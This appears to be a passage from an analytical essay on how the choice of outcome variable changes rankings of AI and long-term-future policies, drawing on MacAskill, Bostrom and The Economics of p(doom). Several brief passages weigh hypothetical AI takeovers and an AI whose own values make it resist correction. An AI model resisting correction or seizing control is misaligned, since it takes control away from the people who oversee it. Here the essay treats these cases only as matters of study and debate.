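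Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker form of the two-peaked assumption. He suggests that most lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

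Much of this disagreement is about how low a future's value must be to count as a failure to survive. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worthless future, a 72% chance of one worth 2% and an 8% chance of one worth 82%. The expected value is then 8%.

| Catastrophe means a future worth | *S* | *F* | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing |
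|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost exactly nothing | 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| Less than a tenth of the 82% future | 8% | 82% | 74 | 1.4 |

The two rows describe the same futures, but one makes flourishing look 36 times as important while the other makes survival look about 50 times as important. Anyone who compares "survival" with "flourishing" should therefore say where they draw the line between them. An advantage of using the expected value as the outcome variable is that it doesn't depend on that line.

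### The difficulty of measuring the whole future

Nobody knows how to measure this outcome, which is its obvious weakness. MacAskill thinks people should assume they have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like. *F* is a share of the best feasible future, so an estimate of 10% compares one unknown with another. Nobody can test such an estimate against a record of past forecasts, as people can with at least some predictions about AI.

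A rough estimate may be enough if the options differ enough in value, but often they don't. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, a safety programme that cuts existential risk by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value. Suppose a constitutional reform would raise *F* by between 0.01 and 1 point. Multiplied by the 80% chance of survival, that is worth between 0.008 and 0.8 points, so the reform could be eight times as good as the safety programme or less than a tenth as good. An analyst would have to choose between them mostly on intuition.

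More evidence wouldn't remove disagreements about value. One person may think that a future with a hundred billion happy people is nearly as good as any future could be. Another may think it loses almost all the possible value, because the reachable universe could support vastly more people. They could agree on every forecast, yet one could put *F* at 90% and the other at 1%. As with the last of Carlsmith's premises, an average of the two figures would describe neither person's values.

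It would be more honest to report the result under several sets of values, together with the probability of catastrophe. If a policy does well under all of them, the disagreement about values doesn't matter for that decision. MacAskill's response is to aim for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could work out what to do. He also says he isn't arguing for abandoning common sense when abstract arguments recommend something that seems wrong or harmful.

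### When survival can be worse than extinction

A future can also have negative value. People who study risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, worry about futures in which enormous numbers of beings suffer, for instance because owners treat digital minds as tools or because warring powers torture them as a threat. In the survival and flourishing model, these futures lower *F*. Trammell and MacAskill assume that *F* is positive, because raising *S* would do harm if *F* were negative.

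Whether it does stay above zero can depend on how much suffering counts. Suffering-focused views give it special weight. Some hold that only suffering matters, some that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, and others that suffering simply counts for more than happiness does. Suppose 95% of survived futures contain happiness worth 10 and 5% contain suffering worth −20:

| Weight on suffering | Expected value given survival |
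|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.95 × 10 − 4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 × 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 20 = −0.5 |

MacAskill, trying to allow for moral uncertainty, estimates that suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. With these invented futures, the value is clearly positive at a weight of 4 and slightly negative at 10. He nevertheless suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on good futures should usually come before work on s-risks. He expects people to miss chances for good more often than they create great evils, and he notes that many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they don't know how to reduce them.

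A suffering-focused altruist would rank priorities quite differently. Turning a decent future into a paradise would matter much less than preventing a vast dystopia, even an unlikely one. Work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic might have little or negative value, because it makes a large future in space more likely, and that future could contain a lot of suffering. Aligning AI would remain attractive, because a misaligned system might spread through space anyway and cause suffering there.

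This doesn't mean that someone with such a view should try to bring about extinction or obstruct people who are trying to prevent it. Billions of people want to live, their rights don't depend on an expected-value calculation, and the calculation rests on guesses about the far future. Suffering-focused altruists can instead work on making the worst outcomes less likely, for example by discouraging cruelty towards digital minds or preventing conflicts between AI systems. People who care mainly about happiness have good reason to support that work too.

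### Spread of power and the values of AI

Policies score well on this outcome if they change who will make the most important decisions or what those people will want. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks and many questions that a count of catastrophes would leave out.

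Spreading power is the clearest case. If AI can improve itself quickly, whichever company or country controls superintelligence might become something like a world government. MacAskill therefore wants either several countries to build superintelligence together, or one country to build it with power divided widely within that country. He suggests that US allies build more data centres and keep their strong positions in the chip supply chain to give them bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already provide parts of that chain that are hard to replace.

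MacAskill himself raises an argument against spreading power that follows from the multiplication model. If five independent decisions each go equally well or badly at random, the average value is 1/32, or 3%. If a single decision-maker gets all five right or wrong to the same degree, the results move together and the average rises to 1/6, or about 17%, although no single decision goes better on average. The average under a single decision-maker would still be higher, at about 5%, if each of their results were a fifth lower, but not if each were a third lower. MacAskill finds this intriguing but wouldn't act on it without much more study, because the record of centralised power is terrible.

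This outcome also makes the values of AI systems more important, not just whether people can control them. Leaders will probably rely on AI for advice, and an AI with some moral character might object where a flattering one would not. Good values could matter even more if control fails. An AI that had taken over but cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth, or build a valuable civilisation of its own. A model whose outcome is the probability of catastrophe may score both of these futures the same as extinction.

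Giving an AI strong moral views of its own involves a trade-off, because it may then be less willing to accept correction. Suppose a future in which humanity survives and stays in control is worth 50, and the chance of an AI takeover is 10%. If a takeover leads to a worthless future, the expected value is 45. Now suppose training the AI to have values of its own raises the chance of a takeover to 12% but makes the resulting future worth 20. The expected value rises to 46.4, even though a takeover has become more likely. If the training makes that future worth only 5, the expected value falls to 44.6. MacAskill is not optimistic about such training as a backup, since developers who failed badly enough to lose control would probably also have failed to give the AI good values.

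### Digital minds, space and temporary rules

The rights of digital minds hardly affect the probability of extinction, but they could affect almost everyone who ever lives. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce faster than humans, use less energy and travel between stars more easily. If they can suffer, a law that treats them as property could cause enormous harm. Giving them full political rights would soon give them almost all the votes. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right arrangement, and he warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control. He wants people to start discussing economic and political rights now, along with welfare, before companies and governments get used to owning these systems.

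Space governance matters for a similar reason. Almost all the resources that anyone could ever use are outside the solar system. MacAskill fears that, in practice, whichever country or company arrives first will keep what it takes, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". Few people are working on the question, so a small group of experts might have a lot of influence. Decisions about mining asteroids could also set precedents long before anyone can reach another star. But the important decisions may come only after AI has transformed the world, and today's work could be useless by then.

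Disasters that kill many people without threatening humanity's survival also matter more on this measure. MacAskill thinks that even a nuclear war from which civilisation recovered could destroy existing democracies and leave a less trusting, less cooperative culture. A pandemic on that scale is much more likely than one that causes extinction.

Since nobody knows the right answers to most of these questions, MacAskill recommends commitments that expire. A treaty on space or AI rights could include a clause that ends it unless its members approve it again. The first agreements behind Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, were temporary, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, countries might spend heavily on gaining influence just before each renewal.

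## The welfare of people now alive as the outcome

A model whose outcome is the value of the long-run future counts everyone who might ever live, but a modeller can instead count only people who are already alive. The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launch dates by the expected remaining life-years of people now alive. On that measure, it is often best to launch within about a decade, even at a high risk of killing everyone. Bostrom's earlier maxipok rule, by contrast, put humanity's survival ahead of almost everything else.

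A model that counts only the welfare of people now alive takes what Bostrom calls the person-affecting perspective, whereas an impersonal perspective also counts possible future generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, and about 170,000 people already die every day. On this view, launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

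### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version of the model has two options: launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People of that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

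If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the next version of the model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year before the launch.

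Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. A year's work then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. During that year 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so the cost is 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, while each death wastes a better chance. The two effects balance when

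risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (about 0.0007), and *r* is the rate of safety progress (0.051 for a 5% yearly fall). Here the answer is 32%, which the world reaches after 8.8 years. The formula gives these best delays, in years:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
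|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

When safety progress is very slow, launching immediately can be best because waiting reduces the risk so little. When progress is very fast, a short wait is best because the work is soon done. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

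### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. In the case that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they change the result as follows:

| Version | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
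| Extra years also matter less to people who already expect many | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, so people have less reason to hurry. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting gives them more reason to hurry. If the quality of life would be ten times higher, a 3% discount rate cuts the best delay from 8.3 years to about five months, because an impatient person minds every year spent waiting for the better life.

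The last refinement uses concave utility, under which each extra year of life adds less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With the medium setting, based on health research, doubling a person's remaining lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth about 84% as much as the remaining life they already have.

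All these delays are also calculated on the assumption that ageing stays as deadly as it is now. If people had 80 years left on average instead of 40, the 8.8-year delay in the basic version would grow to 19.4 years. Better anti-ageing medicine would therefore make waiting less harmful to people now alive. Bostrom considers this possibility but doesn't estimate its probability, which is a serious gap in a model where nearly all the benefit of AI comes from longer lives.

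### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. The easiest gains might take weeks or months, good progress might continue for another year or so, and after that progress would slow. In this version the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

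A pause also gives people time to run tests. Bostrom models a developer who thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The first test comes once safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, to an average of 40%. A dangerous system is more likely to fail the test, so a pass lowers the average to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer should therefore choose a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date.

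These calculations assume that people can freely choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push AI work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose lifespan sets the date

The best time to launch depends on how many years a person has left, so people can disagree about it in ways that an average of 40 remaining years doesn't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone with 10 years left does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 15 years.

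Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that a life is complete at about 70 and gains little from further years would favour a later date, because it gives more weight to young people, who could lose decades if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

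### An economic model with a much lower limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* also counts welfare, but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It imagines a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity as a whole and adds up the utility of its consumption over all future years, discounting later years. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If well-aligned AI takes over, consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year. If misaligned AI takes over, everyone dies at once and utility falls to zero.

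How much risk the planner should accept depends mainly on risk aversion, θ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth, the limits are:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The paper treats 1.5 as realistic. Above 1, utility has an upper limit, so once people are rich, faster growth can add very little to their utility, while extinction would still eliminate all of their future utility.

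The 0.28% figure is less reliable than it looks because it implies that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to stay alive. That multiple is far too high, and it puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling on welfare already. If people consume ten times the minimum, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 20%.

The paper also estimates how much the planner would pay for safety, using a θ of 1 to be conservative. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever. At 30% growth, people left with an eighth of their consumption would still return to the original level in about seven years. Even if the chance of immediate extinction were only 1%, with a further 1% chance that a well-aligned AI went wrong and killed everyone after 50 years, the planner would pay about 25% of consumption a year. The paper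 concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Bostrom's model supports spending on safety as well. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year instead of 5%, average life expectancy rises from about 774 years to 1,059, even though the best launch date comes a year and a half sooner. The two papers disagree much more about whether to accept the remaining risk than about whether to reduce it.

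### Why 97% and 0.28% can both come from welfare

Most of the gap between the planner's model and Bostrom's simplest model comes from how each treats individual deaths. The planner's utility function also has a ceiling, which Bostrom's simplest model lacks, but this difference explains less of the gap.

*The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that humanity would continue without risky AI, with new people replacing the old, so extinction destroys that future. It doesn't model individual deaths, and successful AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. In Bostrom's model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without AI. Extinction takes those years from them, and success gives them 1,400.

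A modeller can separate these assumptions by keeping the planner's utility function, including its ceiling, but applying it to people whose life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,400.

| What the model counts | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people now alive | 0% | 97% |
| Life-years of people now alive | 3% | 44% |
| The planner's utility, for people now alive who could live 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
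| The planner's utility, for humanity as a whole | 3% | 0.28% |

Discounting accounts for the fall from 97% to 44%. Replacing life-years with the planner's utility makes almost no difference as long as the model follows the same people. The limit falls sharply only when the model counts a humanity that continues after those people die and assumes that AI does not lengthen later lives.

The unit can matter just as much. Suppose a modeller counts years of human life no matter who lives them, and the population stays the same size. Longer lives then add nothing to the total, because one person who lives 1,400 years replaces about 19 who live 73. Curing ageing, the main benefit in Bostrom's model, would be worth nothing, and only the risk of extinction would affect the result.

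### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest model therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors live another 1,400 years in either case. Both yield an average of 42 life-years per person, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now.

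Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse. The second would leave 3% of humanity alive, about 240 million people, which is enough to rebuild. The refined versions have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, launching after 8.8 years at a 32% risk scores the same as launching then with the certainty of killing 32% of people.

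Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These are good reasons to reject the second launch, but they all concern something other than total life-years. Anyone who accepts them needs a different outcome variable, or a limit on what people may do to increase this one.

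Death is also the worst result in the model, but a future in which powerful people or AI systems kept others alive and miserable would need a negative score. On the model's terms, a 3% chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good would outweigh the 40 years a person can expect now.

### What people want besides more years

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone's preferences look like the ones in Bostrom's model. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess and not a survey result, but people's preferences do differ from the model's. People want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and some don't want to live for centuries.

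Bostrom suggests that people's wishes for one another roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. That is plausible within a family, but no opposing wish cancels the wish for humanity to continue. The model leaves that wish out, even though the people who have it are alive today. A modeller who counts only existing people therefore still has to choose whether to count just their lifespans or, more broadly, everything they care about.

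Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent limits which options a decision-maker may choose, so a higher score on any outcome variable can't make up for the lack of it.

### People not yet born

Leaving out future generations makes the largest difference. Take the starting risk of 50%, falling by 5% a year, once more, and ignore every danger except the launch itself:

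| Launch date | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 years | 50% |
| In 8.8 years | 774 years | 68% |
| In 22 years | 694 years | 84% |
| In 50 years | 414 years | 96% |

Both columns are based on the same facts. Of these options, a 50-year delay gives the best chance of survival but the lowest life expectancy, because most people now alive would die during the wait. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper had already shown that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk.

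Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral theories bargain over what to do, and thinks it is worth working out what each member would want. He also argues that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. He limits the paper to this perspective, as its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates, and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. Haggstrom considers this a form of deniability, because Bostrom can tell critics that the conclusions are only what one perspective implies and not his own recommendations.

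Even a modest concern for future generations changes Bostrom's answer a great deal. If people now alive gave up a tenth of their best attainable life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Bostrom is still entitled to study one moral view at a time, and many people do care more about those now alive than about distant generations.

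## How the choice of outcome changes the ranking of policies

In defining an outcome variable, a modeller chooses whose welfare counts, how far ahead to look and what kind of scale to use, usually with some decision in mind.

| Case | Outcome | Type of attribute | Time horizon | Whose welfare counts | Decision served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney and McDaniels on climate | Near-term effects, plus the position at the end | Mixed, with proxies for the end position | About 20 years | People in those years, and later generations through the proxies | Which climate policy to adopt now |
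| Scenario models of cyberattacks | Expected damage | Natural (dollars) | One year | Whoever bears the losses | Which defences to strengthen |
| California's SB 53 | Casualties or damage above a threshold | Natural | One incident | People hurt and owners of property | What developers must assess and report |
| Carlsmith | Probability of existential catastrophe | Constructed | Until 2070 | Everyone who might live, through the definition of catastrophe | None directly |
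| AI Impacts survey | Probabilities of five grades of result | Constructed | No fixed date | Humanity | None directly |
| Ord's existential security | Total existential risk is low | Constructed | As long as humanity could last | Present and future generations | Humanity's long-term strategy |
| MacAskill's survival and flourishing | Expected value of the future | Constructed | The whole future | All beings who might ever live | Which problems to work on |
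| Bostrom's launch model | Expected life-years | Natural, with adjustments for quality | The lifetimes of people now alive | People now alive | When to launch superintelligence |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Discounted utility of consumption | Constructed | All future years | Humanity as a whole | How much risk to accept, and what to pay for safety |

Natural attributes usually come with short time horizons, but Bostrom's life-years are an exception. A year of life is easy to understand, but no one has lived for 1,400 years, so a familiar unit doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast.

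Even when people agree on what each policy would do, the choice of outcome determines which of its effects count.

### Four invented policies

Every number in this example is invented. Without any new policy, the world has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If it does avoid one, it has a 50% chance of reaching a stable safe state. On a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a future with a stable safe state is worth 0.4 and one that remains exposed to catastrophe is worth 0.1. The expected value is therefore

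0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

This is the survival and flourishing model from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), except that flourishing now depends on whether the world becomes stable and how good it is in either case. There are four policies to choose from:

- Policy A pays for alignment research, which raises the chance of survival to 83%.
- Policy B is an international agreement that lapses unless its members renew it. It raises survival to 81% and the chance of stability, given survival, to 56%.
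- Policy C creates a permanent and repressive world authority. It raises survival to 84% and stability to 60%, but a stable future is then worth only 0.25.
- Policy D pays for work on values and on spreading power. It leaves both probabilities alone and raises the value of a stable future to 0.46.

Policies B and D resemble proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which distinguishes delaying lock-in from improving its result. A treaty that countries must keep renewing delays an irreversible decision, while spreading power over AGI makes a better result more likely when the decision comes. Policy C is a harsher version of the world government described in the same paper.

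Each policy divides the probability among three end states:

| Policy | Catastrophe | Survival without stability | Stable safe state | Value if stable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| A | 17% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 0.40 | 0.2075 |
| B | 19% | 35.6% | 45.4% | 0.40 | 0.217 |
| C | 16% | 33.6% | 50.4% | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| D | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.224 |

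For policy C, the chance of a stable safe state is 0.84 × 0.60, or 50.4%, which leaves 33.6% for survival without stability. The expected value is 0.504 × 0.25 + 0.336 × 0.1, or about 0.16. Subtracting the row without a policy gives the gains:

| Policy | Gain in survival | Gain in the chance of a stable safe state | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
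| C | 0.04 | 0.104 | −0.040 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |

The policies rank C, A, B, D from best to worst on survival, and C, B, A, D on the chance of a stable safe state. On expected value, they rank D, B, A, C, and the repressive authority is worse than doing nothing. People who accept every number in the example could still disagree about whether C is the best policy or the worst.

The decomposition formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* shows why C lowers expected value. The higher chance of survival adds 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, but the lower value of the future given survival subtracts 0.84 × 0.06, or about 0.05.

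### What would change the order

How bad is the repression? Policy C breaks even with doing nothing when the value of its stable future, *v*, satisfies

0.84 × (0.6 × *v* + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20

which gives a *v* of about 0.33. To overtake D and come first, C would need a *v* of about 0.38. Someone who thinks a repressive world would be only slightly worse than a free one, at 0.38 against 0.40, should therefore choose C even on expected value.

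The definition of existential catastrophe affects C's rank even more. If a permanent repressive authority counts as a catastrophe, so do the 50.4% of futures that C makes stable. C's chance of survival then falls to 33.6% and its chance of a stable safe state to zero, so it drops from first to last on both measures. Its expected value is still 0.16, because reclassifying a future doesn't change how good it is.

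Policy D comes first on expected value only if it raises the value of a stable future above about 0.443. If it raised that value only to 0.42, it would add 0.008 to expected value, barely more than alignment research and less than half as much as the renewable agreement. Nobody can measure the difference between 0.42 and 0.46, so D's first place depends on the least certain number in the example.

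A pessimist about survival should also be less keen on D, because a better future is worth little if people are unlikely to reach it. If the starting chance of survival is 20% instead of 80% and each policy's effects stay the same size, alignment research still adds 0.0075, but D adds only 0.006. The two tie at a starting chance of 25%. People who work on alignment and people who work on better futures may therefore disagree partly about the odds of survival, even if they all want the best possible long-run future.

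The three outcomes give the same ranking if policies change only the chance of survival. With stability fixed at 50% and the average value of surviving futures fixed at 0.25, the chance of a stable safe state is always half the chance of survival, and the expected value is always a quarter of the chance of survival. The order is then C, A, B, D on all three. A modeller can therefore use the probability of catastrophe without answering the harder questions about stability and value, but should first check that none of the policies changes what survivors' lives would be like.

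### A company releasing a model

Keeney's tests of whether an objective is essential and controllable can help to match an outcome to a decision.

A company with a finished model can release it, delay it, limit who may use it or add safeguards. These options affect the chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and they include most of what the company can do about it. Expected casualties and damage therefore pass both tests fairly well. Long-run value fails the controllability test, since these options leave out the company's lobbying, its published research and its choice of what to build next.

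The narrow outcome is good enough for the company's decision if the release options differ only in how likely they are to cause a disaster, because the three rankings then agree. But a decision about which values to train into the model could also affect how good a stable future is, and a count of casualties would not measure that effect.

Small risks can also add up across releases. If a company makes 20 releases and each adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 2%. A release team that looks at one model at a time may approve all 20. The company's board therefore needs a wider frame, covering all the releases, to set a limit on total risk that the release team can then apply. The summary of Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* describes decision frames as naturally nested in this way.

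### A legislature setting a threshold

Legislators have to choose both the quantity that triggers a law and the objective the law is meant to protect. Casualties and damage work well as triggers because a court can establish them. Existential catastrophe would be useless as a trigger because there might be no court left to establish that it had happened.

The wider outcomes are more useful for checking whether the law as a whole is a good idea, because a legislature can change far more than the chance of survival. It can give an agency emergency powers, and decide whether those powers expire and who may remove the people in charge. If it compared drafts only by the probability of catastrophe, it would prefer something like policy C.

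A bill about AI developers is only one of the ways a legislature can affect the future. Other bills usually cover election law, policing and the government's own use of AI. So legislators can reasonably give the AI bill a narrower objective, such as preventing mass harm from privately developed models, as long as they deal with concentrated power elsewhere.

The purpose of a threshold also affects how cautious the estimates should be. Jackson and colleagues observe that many risk models cover only some scenarios and so probably give a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose a law forbids releasing a system with a yearly risk above 1%. If the scenarios in the model add up to 0.8% and the ones it leaves out would add 0.3%, the system is over the limit even though its estimated risk is below it. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest using conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates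 when deciding whether a system is safe enough. An incomplete model may still be good enough for comparing how much risk two safeguards remove.

### A funder dividing a budget

Long-run value suits a funder better than it suits the other two decision-makers. A foundation can choose between alignment research, treaty work and work on values, which affect different parts of the calculation. If it measured only survival, it would give policy D nothing, however good the work was. The foundation can't control whether governments sign a treaty, but a model of long-run value includes most of what it can fund.

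A funder also has to compare gains per dollar, which can change the order again. Suppose A costs 25 million dollars, B costs 150 million and D costs 100 million.

| Policy | Gain in expected value | Cost | Gain per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0075 | $25 million | 0.030 |
| B | 0.017 | $150 million | 0.011 |
| D | 0.024 | $100 million | 0.024 |

Alignment research now ranks first, even though its total gain is the smallest of the three. The foundation should start there. If D's gain is proportional to spending, 25 million dollars spent on D adds 0.006, so the foundation should switch to D once the next 25 million for alignment research would add less than that.

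Funders can pay for combinations too. The summary of Keeney's book suggests looking for options that do well on each objective separately, then on pairs of objectives. If B and D don't interfere with each other, doing both gives

0.81 × (0.56 × 0.46 + 0.44 × 0.1) ≈ 0.244

Combining policies B and D produces a gain of 0.044, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (0.041), because D improves a state that B makes more likely. The combination also raises the chances of survival and of a stable safe state, so people who disagree about the outcome variable might still support it.

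Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* column advises against collecting information that doesn't help show how well the options meet the fundamental objectives. Leaving costs aside, a better estimate of the starting chance of survival wouldn't change the expected-value ranking if every plausible figure were between 60% and 90%. Evidence on whether D raises the value of a stable future to 0.42 or 0.46 could change the ranking. A funder choosing between the four policies should therefore study D's effect first, even though the probability of catastrophe gets more attention.

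### One score or several

A modeller can combine all outcomes into one utility score, or report several outcomes separately and let the decision-maker weigh them. Climate economists have faced the same choice. *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs* (Garner, Reed and Keller, 2016) examines DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the US Environmental Protection Agency has used to put a price on carbon emissions. Modellers normally use it to find the policy with the highest expected utility from consumption, giving later years less weight.

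Garner and colleagues kept that utility score and added three other objectives: the reliability of keeping warming below two degrees Celsius, the damage from climate change, and the cost of cutting emissions. They mapped the policies that couldn't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Across these policies, the reliability of meeting the two-degree limit ranged from 0% to 100%. The policy with the highest utility cut emissions relatively slowly and so couldn't meet the limit. Because of discounting, it most resembled the policy that minimised the cost of cutting emissions.

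They also found compromises, including a policy with much larger cuts that greatly reduced climate damage and made the limit easier to meet, for a fairly modest loss of utility. A reader who saw only the best policy by utility would not have known about this option. The exact results depend on a simple model, but the same thing can happen with AI. A report that gave only expected value would recommend policy D without mentioning that alignment research would cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points.

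Reporting more outcomes helps only if they include the ones that matter. Policy C beats every other policy on survival and the chance of a stable safe state, so a committee that saw only those two outcomes would think it had no trade-off to make. Once expected value is included, each of the four policies is worse than each of the others on at least one outcome, and the committee has to decide what it cares about.

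The best argument for a single score is that someone still has to choose a policy, and people who weigh a table of outcomes by intuition may do it inconsistently. *Identifying, prioritizing, and using multiple objectives* (Keeney, 2013) describes an executive who calls delivery time more important than cost. If one shipper takes three days and charges €720,000, and another takes four days and charges €250,000, the executive may well choose the slower one, because saving €470,000 is worth more than a day. Likewise, "survival matters more than flourishing" can't settle a choice between A and D. That choice depends on whether three more percentage points of survival are worth more than raising the value of a stable future from 0.40 to 0.46.

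It therefore makes sense to report the separate outcomes first, then a combined score with its weights stated. Readers who disagree with the weights can use their own without redoing the forecasts.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models and comparing their results. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard higher, and that shared ranking can matter more for a decision than the exact figures. The comparison works when the models estimate the same outcome. If a survival model ranks C above D and a long-run value model ranks D above C, both may be factually correct and differ only in their outcome variable.

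### The Longterm Wiki's two outcomes

Longterm Wiki's *Ultimate Outcomes* models the AI transition with two final outcomes, whether an existential catastrophe occurs and how good the future is in the long term. It warns that measures such as authoritarian control might reduce the chance of catastrophe but make the long-term future worse, and it calls a world that is safe but locked into authoritarian rule a "safe dystopia". Policy C would show up as a trade-off in this model, which is an advantage over reporting only the probability of catastrophe.

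The page says that people shouldn't sacrifice one outcome entirely for the other, but it doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. That is enough to organise a discussion, but not to decide whether to adopt C.

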